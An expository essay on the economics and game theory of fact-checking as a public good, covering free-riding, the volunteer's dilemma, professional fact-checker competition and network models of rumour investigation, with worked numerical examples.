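# Fact-checking as a public good: free-riding, cooperation and the supply of verification

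## Why checking a claim is a public good

Fact-checking means finding out whether a claim is true and telling others the result. The checker spends time or money, while most of the people who benefit contribute nothing. Economists call goods with this property public goods, and game theorists have used the same ideas to study who will check a claim when everyone could leave it to someone else.

Suppose ten people in a group chat read that the tap water in their town is unsafe this week. Any of them could check in twenty minutes by ringing the water company and comparing its notices with the message. If each member would give up five minutes to know, the answer is worth fifty minutes to the group and takes twenty to get, so the ten are better off if someone checks. But no member would spend twenty minutes on something worth five to them, and if they all wait for someone else to check, nobody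 finds out.

### What is public about a check

Adding up the ten benefits makes sense only because one member's knowing the answer leaves no less of it for the others. The entry *Public Goods* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the modern form of this idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods that everyone enjoys in common. Economists now call them non-rival. In 1959 Richard Musgrave proposed a different test, which was whether people can be kept from using the good. A public good is usually defined as both non-rival and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily stop others from using it. Street lighting meets both conditions. A film in a cinema is non-rival until the seats run out, but the cinema can exclude people who don't have tickets, so economists call it a club good.

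A finished check is non-rival, since ten people or ten million can know that the water is safe. The checker's time is rival, because she cannot use the same twenty minutes to check the next rumour. Whether anyone can exclude others from the result depends on what she does with it. If she keeps it to herself, it improves only her own decision and works as a private good. Behind a newspaper's paywall, it is a club good. Once she posts it in the chat, it is public for ten people, and on an open website it is public for anyone who looks. Some owners of such knowledge have good reason to exclude others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that markets undersupply the data and tools for verification, and that firms left to themselves will hold records of rare failures as a private advantage.

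Publishing a fact-check is still not enough, because readers also have to believe it. Başkent, Bhattacherjee and Li (2022), in *Applications of Game Theory and Epistemic Logic to Fact-Checking*, model a published verdict as a public announcement in epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge. In that logic, announcements are true by assumption, and everyone who hears one updates what they know. Real readers can ignore or distrust a verdict, so the public benefit of a fact-check is limited to those who see and accept it, whereas national defence protects even people who never wanted it.

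In *Incentivizing the Dissemination of Truth Versus Fake News in Social Networks*, Ehsanfar and Mansouri (2017) gave an early description of truth as a public good in this sense. They argued that investigation is expensive and that journalists and ordinary users sometimes skip it because they assume somebody else has already validated the information. They use "truth" to mean the outcome of a contest in which the side with more active volunteers can expect its message to dominate, which is broader than a single verdict.

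*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to compare private and public information. Groups of eight face a possible loss, which they avoid if enough members contribute to a common effort, but nobody knows how many are needed. A member can pay a small fee to find out. In one version only the buyer can use the answer, and in another the whole group hears it. Sharing lets one buyer coordinate everyone willing to act on the information, and groups begin to cooperate at lower levels of risk. Below the level of risk where this cooperation begins, buyers earn less than members who listen without paying. At higher risk buyers can earn more, partly because listeners have no information to act on in groups where nobody bought it. The paper suggests viewing the buyers as people who verify information and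 correct others. The analogy is reasonable, though in this part of the model the bought information is always right and everyone in the group trusts it.

There is some disagreement about whether a check is a public good when the checker tells no one the result. She may still protect her friends, because she stops forwarding the false message. *Optimal Verification of Rumors* treats verification as an inoculation against believing a rumour. Economic models of vaccination usually count such protection as a local public good, one that benefits the people nearby. The authors say that this does not hold in their framework, where the outcome of interest is how widely the truth spreads rather than how far the harm does.

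Making claims easier to check can leave every type of reader worse off, even when it leads to more checking. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), this can happen because the person making the claim may respond to the prospect of being checked by disclosing less.

### What the checker keeps for herself

If a check brought its author nothing, only altruists would ever make one. In practice she gets at least a better decision of her own, and Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, work out how much that is worth. Take a person who believes a claim with probability *x* and must act as if it were true or as if it were false. She can buy a test that proves a true claim with probability *p* and never proves a false one. The test raises her chance of acting correctly by

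- *px*, if *x* is at most 1/2;
- 1 − (2 − *p*)*x*, if *x* lies between 1/2 and 1/(2 − *p*);
- nothing, if *x* is higher still.

With a test that succeeds half the time, the gain from testing peaks at 1/4 for someone who is exactly undecided and reaches zero at a belief of 2/3. Someone who is 90 percent sure will act on the claim even after a failed test, so she has no reason of her own to run one. This is a problem for the supply of checks, because confident believers may well be the people most ready to pass a claim on. Each person in the model cares only about her own action, so she ignores the use that later people make of her result when she decides whether to test. A bounty can give even a convinced person a reason to test.

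Checking claims can also earn fact-checkers a reputation for accuracy. Başkent and colleagues describe two fact-checkers who judge the same news item and compete to look accurate. If both are right, they get 2 points each. If only one is right, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both are wrong, they get 1 each. Being right therefore scores higher whatever the rival does, and the pair's total is highest when both are right. Başkent and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. Their game instead suggests that rivalry over reputation can pull checkers towards the truth, though it assumes that finding the truth takes no effort or money.

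A checker may also want to defeat an opponent. In another of their games, a governing party gains when its own fact-checkers and the opposition's reach the same verdict on a disputed fact, and the opposition gains when the verdicts differ. The payoffs do not depend on whether the fact is true. Such partisans could work hard and publish a great deal, but the public would get accurate checks only where accuracy happened to serve one side.

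Economists call a public good impure when it comes with a private good that pays for it. The encyclopedia's standard example is the British lighthouse, which shipowners financed through dues at the ports. A check is similarly impure, and how serious the free-riding is depends on the check's private returns. If one member of the chat has a newborn at home and the answer is worth thirty minutes of her time, she will make the call for her own sake, and the other nine will get the result without any effort.

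### The standard game, in numbers

Experimenters study the general problem with the public goods game. In the version that *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* reports, four players each hold 20 units of money and decide how many to give to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, whoever gave. Each unit given therefore returns 0.4 to every player, and the textbook publisher CORE Econ writes a player's income as

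(20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × total contributions.

| | You give 20 | You give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The other three give 20 each | 32 | 44 |
| The other three give nothing | 8 | 20 |

If all four players put their 20 units into the pot, each ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If one player holds back while the other three give, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player who gives 20 units loses 12, because the gift brings back only 8. The other three players gain 8 each, 24 in all. In fact-checking, the units are minutes of effort and the pot is what the group knows.

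A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In this game's equilibrium, nobody gives anything, even though all four players prefer the outcome in which everybody gives. Real players usually give part of their money, at least in the early rounds.

A free-rider here is someone who relies on other people's checks without contributing to any. The term does not cover the person who spreads the false claim, who may have checked it carefully and be lying. *The Free Rider Problem*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives three conditions under which the incentive to free-ride tends to arise: each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, she would probably lose more than she gained by contributing, and her choice has little effect on theirs. A few people may then supply the good for many others, or nobody may supply it.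 If nobody does, the free-rider problem still exists, but there are no free-riders because there are no checks to rely on.

The same entry warns against treating every such problem as a prisoner's dilemma, and fact-checking can be an exception. In the game above, giving nothing is best whatever the others do. The parent with the newborn would prefer someone else to ring the water company, but if nobody else will, she would rather ring than not know. "Nobody checks" is therefore not an equilibrium, but "she checks and the rest wait" is.

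### One check, several, or as many as possible

The four-player game adds contributions together, but many public goods work differently, as Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under a best-shot rule, the group benefits only from the largest contribution. Under a weakest-link rule, it gets only the level of the smallest, as when each person maintains one stretch of a sea wall. Hirshleifer found that undersupply is worse under best-shot than under simple addition, and milder under weakest-link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

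Claims differ in the same way, and for many of them one competent check is enough. An old flood photograph recirculated as today's is debunked once somebody finds the original. Başkent and colleagues model this as a group of volunteers in which everyone gets 0 if nobody checks. If somebody does, the checker gets *x* − *δ* and the others get *x*, where *δ* is the effort of checking. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Hirshleifer's result implies that waiting for someone else to check does the most damage for these easily settled claims.

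Other claims need a minimum number of checkers before a verdict has any influence. Calling a politician's summary of an economic study "misleading" is a judgement, and one person's judgement may persuade nobody. Başkent and colleagues represent an association of fact-checkers as a weighted vote, in which a verdict passes when the members behind it hold at least a set fraction of the total weight. With five equal members and a fraction of three-fifths, a verdict needs three checks, so two produce nothing and a fourth is unnecessary. Ehsanfar and Mansouri also use a threshold, and volunteers' contributions are wasted if too few people volunteer to reach it. A threshold of one gives the earlier case in which a single check serves everyone. If the threshold is the whole group, every member has a veto, which is the weakest-link case. If every verdict needs a regulator's consent, the regulator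 has a veto even when no other member does.

Treating verification as the sum of everyone's checking suits a collection of claims better than a single claim. In a two-hour speech or a week of viral posts, each claim that somebody checks leaves one fewer in doubt. The sum can also fit a single claim about a quantity, such as the size of a crowd, where each additional count narrows the estimate. Başkent and colleagues have no game in which contributions add up this way. Of their eight games, only the volunteers' game includes checking that reduces the payoff of the player who does it. The other seven concern which verdict to give or how to agree on one, so they cannot show free-riding on the work of checking.

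When a result depends on people's combined effort, the person who does the work may not be the one who can do it most easily. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses two people whose total effort keeps a system running. In equilibrium, the one with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free-rides. It would be more efficient for the person with the lower cost to do it, even if they benefit less. For example, a nurse in a group chat might be able to settle a medical rumour in five minutes but have little use for the answer, while a worried patient spends an evening on it.

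### How one person's checking affects the next person's

Actions are strategic substitutes when the more others do, the less a person gains by doing the same. In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé and colleagues describe how, when one person in a network provides more of a public good, the neighbours free-ride and provide less. A check that settles a matter for everyone is a clear substitute for any further check.

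Actions are strategic complements when a person benefits more from acting as more other people act. The lecture notes *Games on Networks* (2013) illustrate this with a majority game, in which a player does better by acting if more than half of her neighbours act, and worse if fewer do. Everyone acting is an equilibrium, and so is nobody acting. Two otherwise identical chats could therefore settle into different habits, with everyone asking for sources in one and nobody asking in the other.

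For threshold claims, where a verdict needs a minimum number of checkers, other people's checks can either raise or lower the value of mine. If a verdict needs three checkers, my check is wasted when fewer than two others check, decisive when exactly two do, and redundant when three or more do. Neither effect occurs in the 20-unit game, because each unit contributed returns 0.4 to its giver whatever the other players do.

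Whether one person's checking discourages or encourages others depends on their motives as well as the type of claim. People who check because they want their friends to be well informed can stop once someone else has done it, but those who check because doing one's share is the norm will do more when they see others checking. The encyclopedia's entry on public goods cites some evidence of both effects from public radio. Donors in one fund drive pledged more when they heard about another listener's large gift, but each dollar of government spending on stations displaced 12 to 19 cents of private donations. Displacement could easily be greater among fact-checkers, because a second check of a claim that everyone regards as settled adds very little, while a second gift still pays for airtime.

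## Models in which one check serves everyone

Members of the group chat that receives the tap-water message face a volunteer's dilemma, since one phone call would settle the question for everyone. Diekmann analysed this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and concluded that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. Later models drop some of his assumptions, and several reverse that conclusion.

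### The volunteer's dilemma

*N* people see a claim. Each decides whether to check it without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who checks loses *c*. If at least one person checks, everyone learns the truth. If nobody checks, each person loses *a*, which is more than *c*.

Everyone is now in the position of the parent with the newborn, who would check if nobody else did. The game therefore has *N* equilibria in which one person checks and the rest rely on her. To reach one of them, the group has to agree on who checks, and people who cannot talk to each other have no way of agreeing. If they are all in the same position, the natural prediction is that each chooses not to check with the same probability *g*. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) derives that probability as follows.

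1. A person who checks loses *c* for certain.
2. A person who stays idle loses *a* if the other *N* − 1 people are all idle too, which happens with probability *g*^(*N*−1). Her expected loss is *a* × *g*^(*N*−1).
3. People leave the decision to chance only if both options cost them the same, so *a* × *g*^(*N*−1) = *c*. Each person therefore stays idle with probability *g* = (*c*/*a*)^(1/(*N*−1)).
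4. The claim goes unchecked if all *N* people stay idle, which has probability *g*^*N* = (*c*/*a*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

This applies even if nobody chooses at random, as long as each person's decision depends on something the others cannot see, such as how busy she is that day.

Suppose that checking costs 1 and not knowing costs 5.

| People in the group | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks | Average number of checks |
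|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.60 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 1.6% | nearly 20% | 1.61 |

A group of 100 makes about as many checks on average as a pair does. In the pair, each person checks four times out of five, so a claim rarely goes unchecked. In the large group, each person checks about one claim in sixty, and about one claim in five goes unchecked. In a group of any size, the chance that all the others fail to check must equal *c*/*a*, here 20 percent, for each person to be indifferent between checking and waiting. The chance that nobody checks is therefore always below *c*/*a*, since that person may check too.

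That indifference also means nobody gains from being in a group. A person who checks loses 1 for certain, and a person who stays idle loses 5 with a probability of one in five, which also averages 1. As Diekmann pointed out, people in this equilibrium do no better than if they had played safe and checked. A group of 100 loses 100 in total on average, the same as if each member had checked the claim alone. Of that loss, 1.6 comes from checking and the rest from the damage done by claims that nobody checked. A single check would have limited the group's total loss to 1.

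Diekmann considered whether players could do better if they were "superrational", meaning that each assumes the others think as she does and chooses the probability of checking that is best if everybody adopts it. In a group of ten, each person would then check 35 percent of the time, the claim would go unchecked only 1.3 percent of the time, and the expected loss would fall from 1 to about 0.4. But this is not an equilibrium, because a selfish member would stop checking. When the other nine check that often, a person who doesn't check expects to lose only 0.1.

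Members who care about one another have less reason to stop checking. Archetti studied animals that warn each other of predators, and extended the game to groups of relatives by counting each relative's loss at a fraction *r* of one's own. The same algebra works for friends, and replaces *c*/*a* in step 3 with *c*/(*a*[1 + *r*(*N* − 1)]). If each member counts another's loss at a tenth of her own, a pair leaves 3 percent of claims unchecked, a group of ten leaves 8 percent and a group of 100 leaves 2 percent. Even this mild concern reverses the effect of size in large groups, because the number of people a check would help grows with the group. This holds only if each person's loss stays the same as the group grows.

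Communication is a more ordinary solution. In a group chat, somebody only needs to write "I'll ring them". Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when players can talk freely. Archetti's example is the Florida scrub jay, whose families take turns as sentinels with little overlap. If *N* people take turns perfectly, each does one check in every *N*, and the group always has its check.

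Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, estimated that between 15 and 36 percent of their experimental subjects would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it, depending on its cost and on whether donors were named. Suppose that 15 percent of people always check, and keep the costs of 1 and 5. In groups of eleven or more, everyone else does best not to check. The chance that nobody checks still falls to 4 percent in a group of 20 and below 1 percent in a group of 30. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, found that laboratory groups of 3 to about 100 people depart from Diekmann's equilibrium.

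Larger groups can also do better if volunteers make each other's work easier, for instance by splitting up the phone calls. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the burden on each volunteer falls steeply as more people volunteer. If that burden starts low enough, the chance of success can rise with the size of the group, even though each member is still less inclined to volunteer.

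### When a search may fail

In Diekmann's game, anyone who checks finds the answer. In Ginzburg's *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), voters choose how hard to look, and more effort raises their chance of finding the answer but does not guarantee it. A voter who finds it tells her contacts, who tell theirs. Voters do not know how many others they will hear from, and each wants her own vote to be right.

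A voter's effort makes a difference only if nobody else's finding reaches her. She therefore searches up to the point where the cost of a little more effort equals the extra chance of success, multiplied by the chance that she hears nothing from others and by *v*, the value to her of knowing. Ginzburg rearranges this condition into a simple formula:

chance of ending up uninformed = 1 / (*h* × *v*)

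Here *h* is the chance that a little more effort succeeds, given that all her effort so far has failed, divided by the cost of that extra effort. The formula doesn't include the number of her connections or other people's effort. These affect the result only by changing how long she searches, which can raise or lower *h*.

More connections always lead each voter to search less. For easy facts, such as how a politician voted, *h* falls as the search goes on, because most people who find the answer find it early. Short searches are then productive, and a well-connected population makes many of them, so more voters end up informed. For hard facts, such as whether the politician is corrupt, *h* rises, because a searcher spends the early hours mostly getting to the point where she might find something. With more connections, more people give up before they get that far, and nobody else can continue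 their searches, because everyone has to start from the beginning.

The case where *h* is constant lies between the two. Suppose that each minute of searching succeeds with a probability of about one in ten, however long the search has lasted, and that knowing the answer is worth fifty minutes of searching. Such searches have exponentially distributed durations, and the chance that they have all failed after a total of *T* minutes is *e*^(−*T*/10). The formula gives a chance of 1/(0.1 × 50), or 20 percent, of ending up uninformed. In a group where everyone hears everything, *T* must then be 10 × ln 5, or about 16 minutes. One person alone searches for 16 minutes, two people search for 8 minutes each, and a hundred people search for ten seconds each. The extra connections don't change the chance of ending up uninformed, because the total effort stays the same.

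The next table compares this case with an easy fact and a hard one. In all three, the chance of finding the answer starts at one in ten per minute. For the easy fact, that chance has halved after ten minutes of unsuccessful searching, and it keeps falling. For the hard fact, the answer is in one of ten documents that each take a minute to read, so the chance rises with every document that doesn't contain it.

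| People who share findings | Easy fact: chance that nobody finds it | Constant *h* | Hard fact: chance that nobody finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 34% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| 100 | just over 20% | 20% | just under 20% |

With two or more people, the figures in the column for the hard fact match those from Diekmann's game, because reading all ten documents takes ten minutes, a fifth of what the answer is worth, and reading half of them is like making a complete check half the time. All the columns approach 20 percent because each person in a very large group searches only very briefly, and all searches start out equally productive. Connections therefore help with easy facts only up to a point, as long as checking takes everyone the same amount of time.

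"Easy" and "hard" describe how the odds of success change during a search, and have little to do with its length. A search that takes months but is no more likely to succeed in the last week than in the first belongs in the middle column. Ginzburg's examples of votes and corruption are plausible illustrations, but someone would have to time real searches to know which claims belong in which column. If corruption belongs in the right column, the model suggests leaving it to a few people who can search for a long time, such as salaried reporters.

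Bergstrom (2017), in *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, found a similar neutrality among passers-by who come upon someone in trouble one after another. If they all have the same preferences, then beyond a certain level of traffic, extra traffic does not bring help sooner, because each passer-by is less likely to stop. When stopping is more trouble for some people than for others, help comes sooner on a busier road. By analogy, a false post with ten times as many readers might take just as long to be corrected, unless correcting it is much easier for some readers than for others.

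Ginzburg also uses the model to study political polarisation. Information is worth most to voters who could go either way. If a government has a 50 percent chance of being competent, a voter who would support it at that probability or higher gains 0.25 from knowing the truth, on Ginzburg's scale. A voter who demands 90 percent gains only 0.05, because she will probably oppose the government anyway. When more voters move towards the extremes, the electorate puts in less effort and a smaller share of voters learns the truth, whether the fact is easy or hard to learn.

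A voter whose own views have not changed can rely less on her contacts, so she searches longer. She ends up better informed about hard facts and worse informed about easy ones. The model leaves out partisans who search for material to use against the other side. Polarisation could well make such partisans more active, and the overall result might then not hold.

### Two professional fact-checkers

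Fact-checking organisations can free-ride on each other too. In *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, Levkun (2022) models a speaker, such as a politician, who wants the public to accept a proposal and would like to call it good even if it isn't. A fact-checker decides in advance how often to check such claims. Each check costs *c* and is inconclusive with probability *f*.

A fact-checker working alone does best to check every time if a check costs less than a certain threshold, and never to check if it costs more. The threshold depends on how much the public's decision matters to the fact-checker. When the public would reject the proposal by default, a partisan fact-checker that wants it rejected never checks, but one that wants it accepted may pay more to confirm a true claim than a neutral fact-checker would. The public can therefore be better off with a partisan, depending on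 how strongly the partisan feels compared with how much the public has to gain.

Suppose two fact-checkers each have a threshold of ten hours, and checks fail one time in four. If one of them always checks, the other's work matters only when the first check fails, so it is worth a quarter of what it would be if the other worked alone. The outcome depends on how many hours a check takes.

- Below 2.5 hours, both always check, and at least one succeeds 94 percent of the time. A lone fact-checker would succeed 75 percent of the time.
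- Between 2.5 and 10 hours, one may do all the checking while the other does none, which gives the public the same 75 percent as before.
- In the same range, there is also an equilibrium in which both check only some of the time, each hoping that the other will do it. At least one then succeeds with probability 1 − (*c*/10)².

When a check takes four hours, this last equilibrium gives 84 percent, so the public still gains from having two fact-checkers. At five hours it gives 75 percent, the same as one alone. At eight hours it gives only 36 percent, even though either fact-checker alone would have checked every claim. In general, with thresholds *c*₁ and *c*₂, the pair does worse than one alone when *c* exceeds √*f* × √(*c*₁*c*₂). The chance of failure, (*c*/10)², is Diekmann's formula for two people, with the threshold in place of the loss *a*.

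This bad outcome occurs only if both fact-checkers decide at the same time. If one could commit first, it would announce that it would not check, and the other would do all the checking. Levkun defends the assumption of simultaneous decisions by pointing to deadlines, which editors at FactCheck.org, an American fact-checking organisation, said had become tighter once national rivals appeared.

For partial checking to be the better policy, checks must also be fallible. If checks never failed, a fact-checker that always checked would give the speaker no reason to lie. The fact-checker would then have only true claims to check, and this saving would make always checking better than checking only some of the time.

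The model does not determine which equilibrium two real organisations would reach. Levkun suggests that free-riding may lead them to divide the market, which would fit the small overlap between the claims that two American fact-checkers examine. Dividing the market is the harmless form of free-riding in this model, because each claim still has one fact-checker who always checks it. A small overlap alone cannot rule out the harmful form, because it does not show how many claims neither organisation checked.

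### Readers who differ in what a check costs them

In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, the readers do the checking themselves. Each has a private cost of checking, which can lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. A check always reveals the truth, and with a given probability the result then goes out to all the other readers. A reader checks only if

her cost < value of knowing × chance that nobody else publishes the answer.

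Suppose two readers each value knowing the truth at forty minutes of their time, and the time each needs to check is equally likely to be anything from zero to fifty minutes. If they cannot share results, each checks when it would take her less than forty minutes, so each learns the truth 80 percent of the time. If every result goes to both, each checks only when it would take her less than about 22 minutes. Each then checks 44 percent of the time, and the chance that a given reader learns the truth falls to 69 percent.

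Sharing has made these readers less informed, but both are better off on average. Each loses 24 minutes without sharing and 17 with it, counting both the time they spend and the mistakes they make. A reader who needs thirty minutes to check used to spend them. She now waits instead, with a 56 percent risk of a loss worth forty minutes, or an expected loss of about 22. For two readers, full sharing makes them less informed whenever each would otherwise check more than about 62 percent of the time.

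These figures treat the speaker's disclosure as fixed. If disclosure is costly enough, the speaker publishes nothing whether or not readers share, so the comparison also holds for the complete game.

Large audiences do much better here than in Diekmann's game. With the same costs and full sharing, the chance that nobody checks is 31 percent for two readers, 17 percent for ten and 4 percent for a hundred. The average number of checks rises from about 1.6 among ten readers to 3.2 among a hundred. In the limit, everyone learns the truth at almost no expected cost.

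By contrast, these costs can be close to zero. In a large enough audience, somebody, such as a chat member who works at the water company, will find the check almost effortless. *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) gives a more general version of this result. When people's costs differ and are private, the chance of success may rise or fall as the group grows, but the average member's welfare always rises. Everyone's expected result approaches that of a single person with the lowest possible cost. If that cost were 0.1 instead of 1, and the loss from not knowing were still 5, each member's expected loss would approach 0.1.

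The harm free-riding does to a large group therefore depends on how easily its best-placed member can check the claim. Among thousands of readers, someone probably recognises the street in the flood photograph. Checking an allegation about a company's accounts may take even the best-placed reader weeks, so a larger audience may bring little improvement. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* lists conditions that could change its result for large audiences, including a minimum effort for any check, a limit on how many contacts each reader has, and a chance of publication that falls as the audience grows.

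### Checks that do not reach or convince everyone

These models also assume that people who find the answer pass it on. In Ginzburg's model, passing it on costs nothing and can never make the finder worse off. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, results are shared automatically, so nobody can withhold an inconvenient one. Real checkers can withhold results, and not every result they publish reaches people.

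A small change to Diekmann's game allows for such failures. Let *s* be the chance that a published check reaches and convinces any particular member of the group. An idle person now loses *a* unless somebody else checks and also gets through to her. Making the two options equally costly again gives

chance that a given person checks = [1 − (*c*/*a*)^(1/(*N*−1))] / *s*,

which is the old probability divided by *s*. In the group of ten, if half of all published checks get through, each member checks 33 percent of the time instead of 16, and the chance that nobody checks drops from 17 percent to 2. Everyone's expected loss is still 1. Free-riding had already used up the whole advantage of sharing, so the members lose nothing when sharing works badly. If a check has less than about one chance in six of getting through, all ten check for themselves.

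This calculation is too optimistic because it gives every published check an independent chance of convincing a reader. A person who distrusts one fact-checker will probably distrust them all. She may check the claim herself if she is undecided, but if she is already sure, she has no reason to, as Cheredina and Lukyanov's calculation showed. She then stays misinformed while the people around her know the truth.

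Believing a fact-check may not be enough either, because in all these models a check has value only if it improves a decision. Levkun describes the evidence on the effects of fact-checking as mixed, and cites an online experiment by Barrera and colleagues from the 2017 French presidential campaign. Checks of Marine Le Pen's claims moved voters' factual beliefs towards the truth but did not change their support for her. If voters expect to vote the same way whatever they learn, the loss *a* from not knowing is close to zero, and in these models they have no reason to check.

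Reading a published check also takes some effort. In Levkun's model, the public sees every result without searching, but he notes that if people had to search, their decision would depend on how often fact-checkers check. Suppose that in Diekmann's game, looking for a published check takes 0.5 units of effort, half as much as making one. Waiting for others then becomes less attractive, and the chance that nobody in the group of ten checks falls from 17 percent to 8 percent. This assumes that a person who looks and finds nothing has no time left to check the claim herself. If looking takes as much effort as checking, nobody relies on anyone else.

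## Models of who checks in a social network

Sometimes the result of a fact-check reaches only the checker's own contacts, as when she mentions it over dinner instead of posting it in a group chat. The shape of the network then affects who checks and how often people repeat each other's work. In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) analysed goods of this kind, which benefit the provider and those directly linked to her.

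### Specialists and their neighbours

In a star network, one hub knows four outer members who do not know each other. As before, checking lowers a person's payoff by 1 and not knowing lowers it by 5. If the hub checks, the outer members have no reason to, and the group loses 1 in total. If all four outer members check, the hub has no reason to, and the group loses 4. Each outer member would then be worse off if she stopped checking, because her only contact is the hub, who has not checked.

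If nobody chooses at random whether to check, these are the only equilibria. An outer member would stop checking if the hub checked too. If the hub didn't check and only some outer members did, the others would have no contact who had checked, so they would check for themselves.

The second equilibrium depends on the hub not passing on what the outer members tell her. If she did, one check would serve all five. For fact-checking, this assumption is reasonable when people trust a result only if they hear it from the person who checked it. It is much less reasonable when the hub can forward a link to the evidence.

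Bramoullé and Kranton found that every network has an equilibrium in which some people do all the work and the rest free-ride. These specialists must meet two conditions:

- No two of them are linked, since either could stop and rely on the other.
- Everyone else is linked to at least one of them, since a person with no such contact would check for herself.

Mathematicians call such a group a maximal independent set. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) point out in *Games Played on Networks* that the number of possible groups can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The theory does not determine which one would form in a real network.

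The arrangement that requires the least total effort may also be the most fragile. Suppose that people can search for as long as they like, and that each wants herself and her contacts to do 20 minutes of searching in total. The hub usually does all 20, but one week she does 19. Each of the four outer members makes up the missing minute. That gives the hub four minutes of other people's work, so she cuts her own to 16. The outer members respond by doing four minutes each, the hub cuts hers to four, and soon she does nothing while each of them does 20. The reverse does not happen, because if one outer member searches less, the hub still has far more than 20 minutes of other people's work and no reason to start searching herself. This problem arises only if people can vary their effort slightly, which they cannot do when checking takes a single phone call.

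A new link can make a network worse off. In two separate stars, each with a hub and four outer members, two checks inform all ten people if the hubs do the checking. If the hubs then become friends, they will not both keep checking, because each would rather rely on the other. When one stops, her four outer members lose their source and check for themselves, so informing everyone now takes five checks, three more than necessary. Other links help, as when the outer members of a star are the ones checking and a friendship between two of them lets one stop.

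Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, found a similar trade-off in a model where people learn over time from their own and their neighbours' successes. Denser networks spread each discovery further but produce less information in total, because people leave discovery to their neighbours, as Ginzburg's voters do. People are therefore best off at an intermediate density.

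### Why some people neither check nor rely on others

In Bramoullé and Kranton's model somebody always checks, because checking is worth most to a person whose contacts do nothing. In Fu and Yang's *Rumor investigation in networks* (2021), checking can be worth nothing to such a person. People can investigate a rumour by looking for an unusual signal that may turn up if the rumour is fake, and their neighbours learn what they find. A person investigates only if an intermediate number of her neighbours do. With more, she free-rides on them, and with fewer, she is a bystander who doesn't investigate at all.

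The bystanders probably arise because one unsuccessful search is weak evidence. Suppose someone gives a rumour a 20 percent chance of being true and will ignore it unless she learns something new. Each investigator finds the signal half the time if the rumour is fake, and never if it is true. Finding the signal would only confirm her decision to ignore the rumour. One unsuccessful search raises her belief that the rumour is true to only 33 percent, and two raise it to 50 percent. She would act differently only after three, which raise it to 67 percent.

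Suppose also that the right decision is worth 100 minutes to her and an investigation takes four.

| Neighbours who investigate | Chance she decides correctly if she does not investigate | Chance if she does | Value of investigating | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 minutes | Bystander |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 10 minutes | Investigator |
| 3 | 90% | 95% | 5 minutes | Investigator |
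| 4 | 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 minutes | Free-rider |

Other people's checks are therefore complements at first and substitutes later, as with the claims that need a minimum number of checkers. In this example nobody in the star investigates. Each of the four outer members needs two contacts who investigate but has only one contact, so none of them starts, and the hub has no one to join. Three friends who all know each other can do better. Once two investigate, the third gains ten minutes' worth of accuracy for four minutes of work, but none has a reason to begin if the others don't.

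Fu and Yang find that in the equilibrium with the fewest bystanders, only people in a core of the network act on what investigators observe, while everyone else acts on what they believed beforehand. Network theorists generally use "core" for a group whose members each have at least a given number of links to others in the group.

Someone who leans towards believing the rumour, by contrast, gains more from the first investigation than from any later one, because a single sign of fakery would change her mind. Bystanders in this example are sceptics, who are right to ignore most rumours but may also ignore a true warning.

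### A true and a false message spreading together

In the models so far, a checker's contacts know that she checked. In *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, 2023), people pass on opinions but cannot show where they got them. Two contradictory messages circulate, such as the truth, "the water is safe", and the rumour, "the water is unsafe". Half the population leans towards each message, and everyone is equally confident in her own side.

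1. She first hears of the question when a contact gives her one of the two messages.
2. She decides how much effort to put into checking it. More effort gives a higher chance of success, and success reveals the truth.
3. If the check fails, she adopts the opinion she leans towards, whichever message she heard.
4. She passes her opinion on to others until she leaves the population, and a newcomer who has not heard of the question replaces her.

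The rumour survives because of the third step. Someone inclined to believe it may first hear of the question from a person who tells her the truth. If she cannot confirm it, she sides with the rumour and starts to spread it. Some checks always fail, because nobody finds it worthwhile to check thoroughly enough to be certain, so spreading the truth also creates new believers in the rumour.

In the long run the numbers of people holding each opinion settle down to a steady state. Merlino and colleagues show that the ratio of truth to rumour is then

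[1 + *h* − 2*β*(*h* − *ℓ*)] / (1 − *h*),

where *h* is the success rate of checks on messages that contradict a person's leaning, *ℓ* is the success rate for messages that agree with it, and *β* is the share of her meetings that are with people who lean the same way. Without any checking the ratio is 1. The rumour disappears only if *h* reaches 1.

A person decides how long to search in the same way as Ginzburg's voters, except that the chance that her leaning is wrong replaces the chance that she hears nothing from others. In this example, as before, every minute of searching has the same chance of success, about one in ten. People start out 80 percent sure of their own side, being right is worth 67 minutes of searching to them, and half of each person's meetings are with like-minded people.

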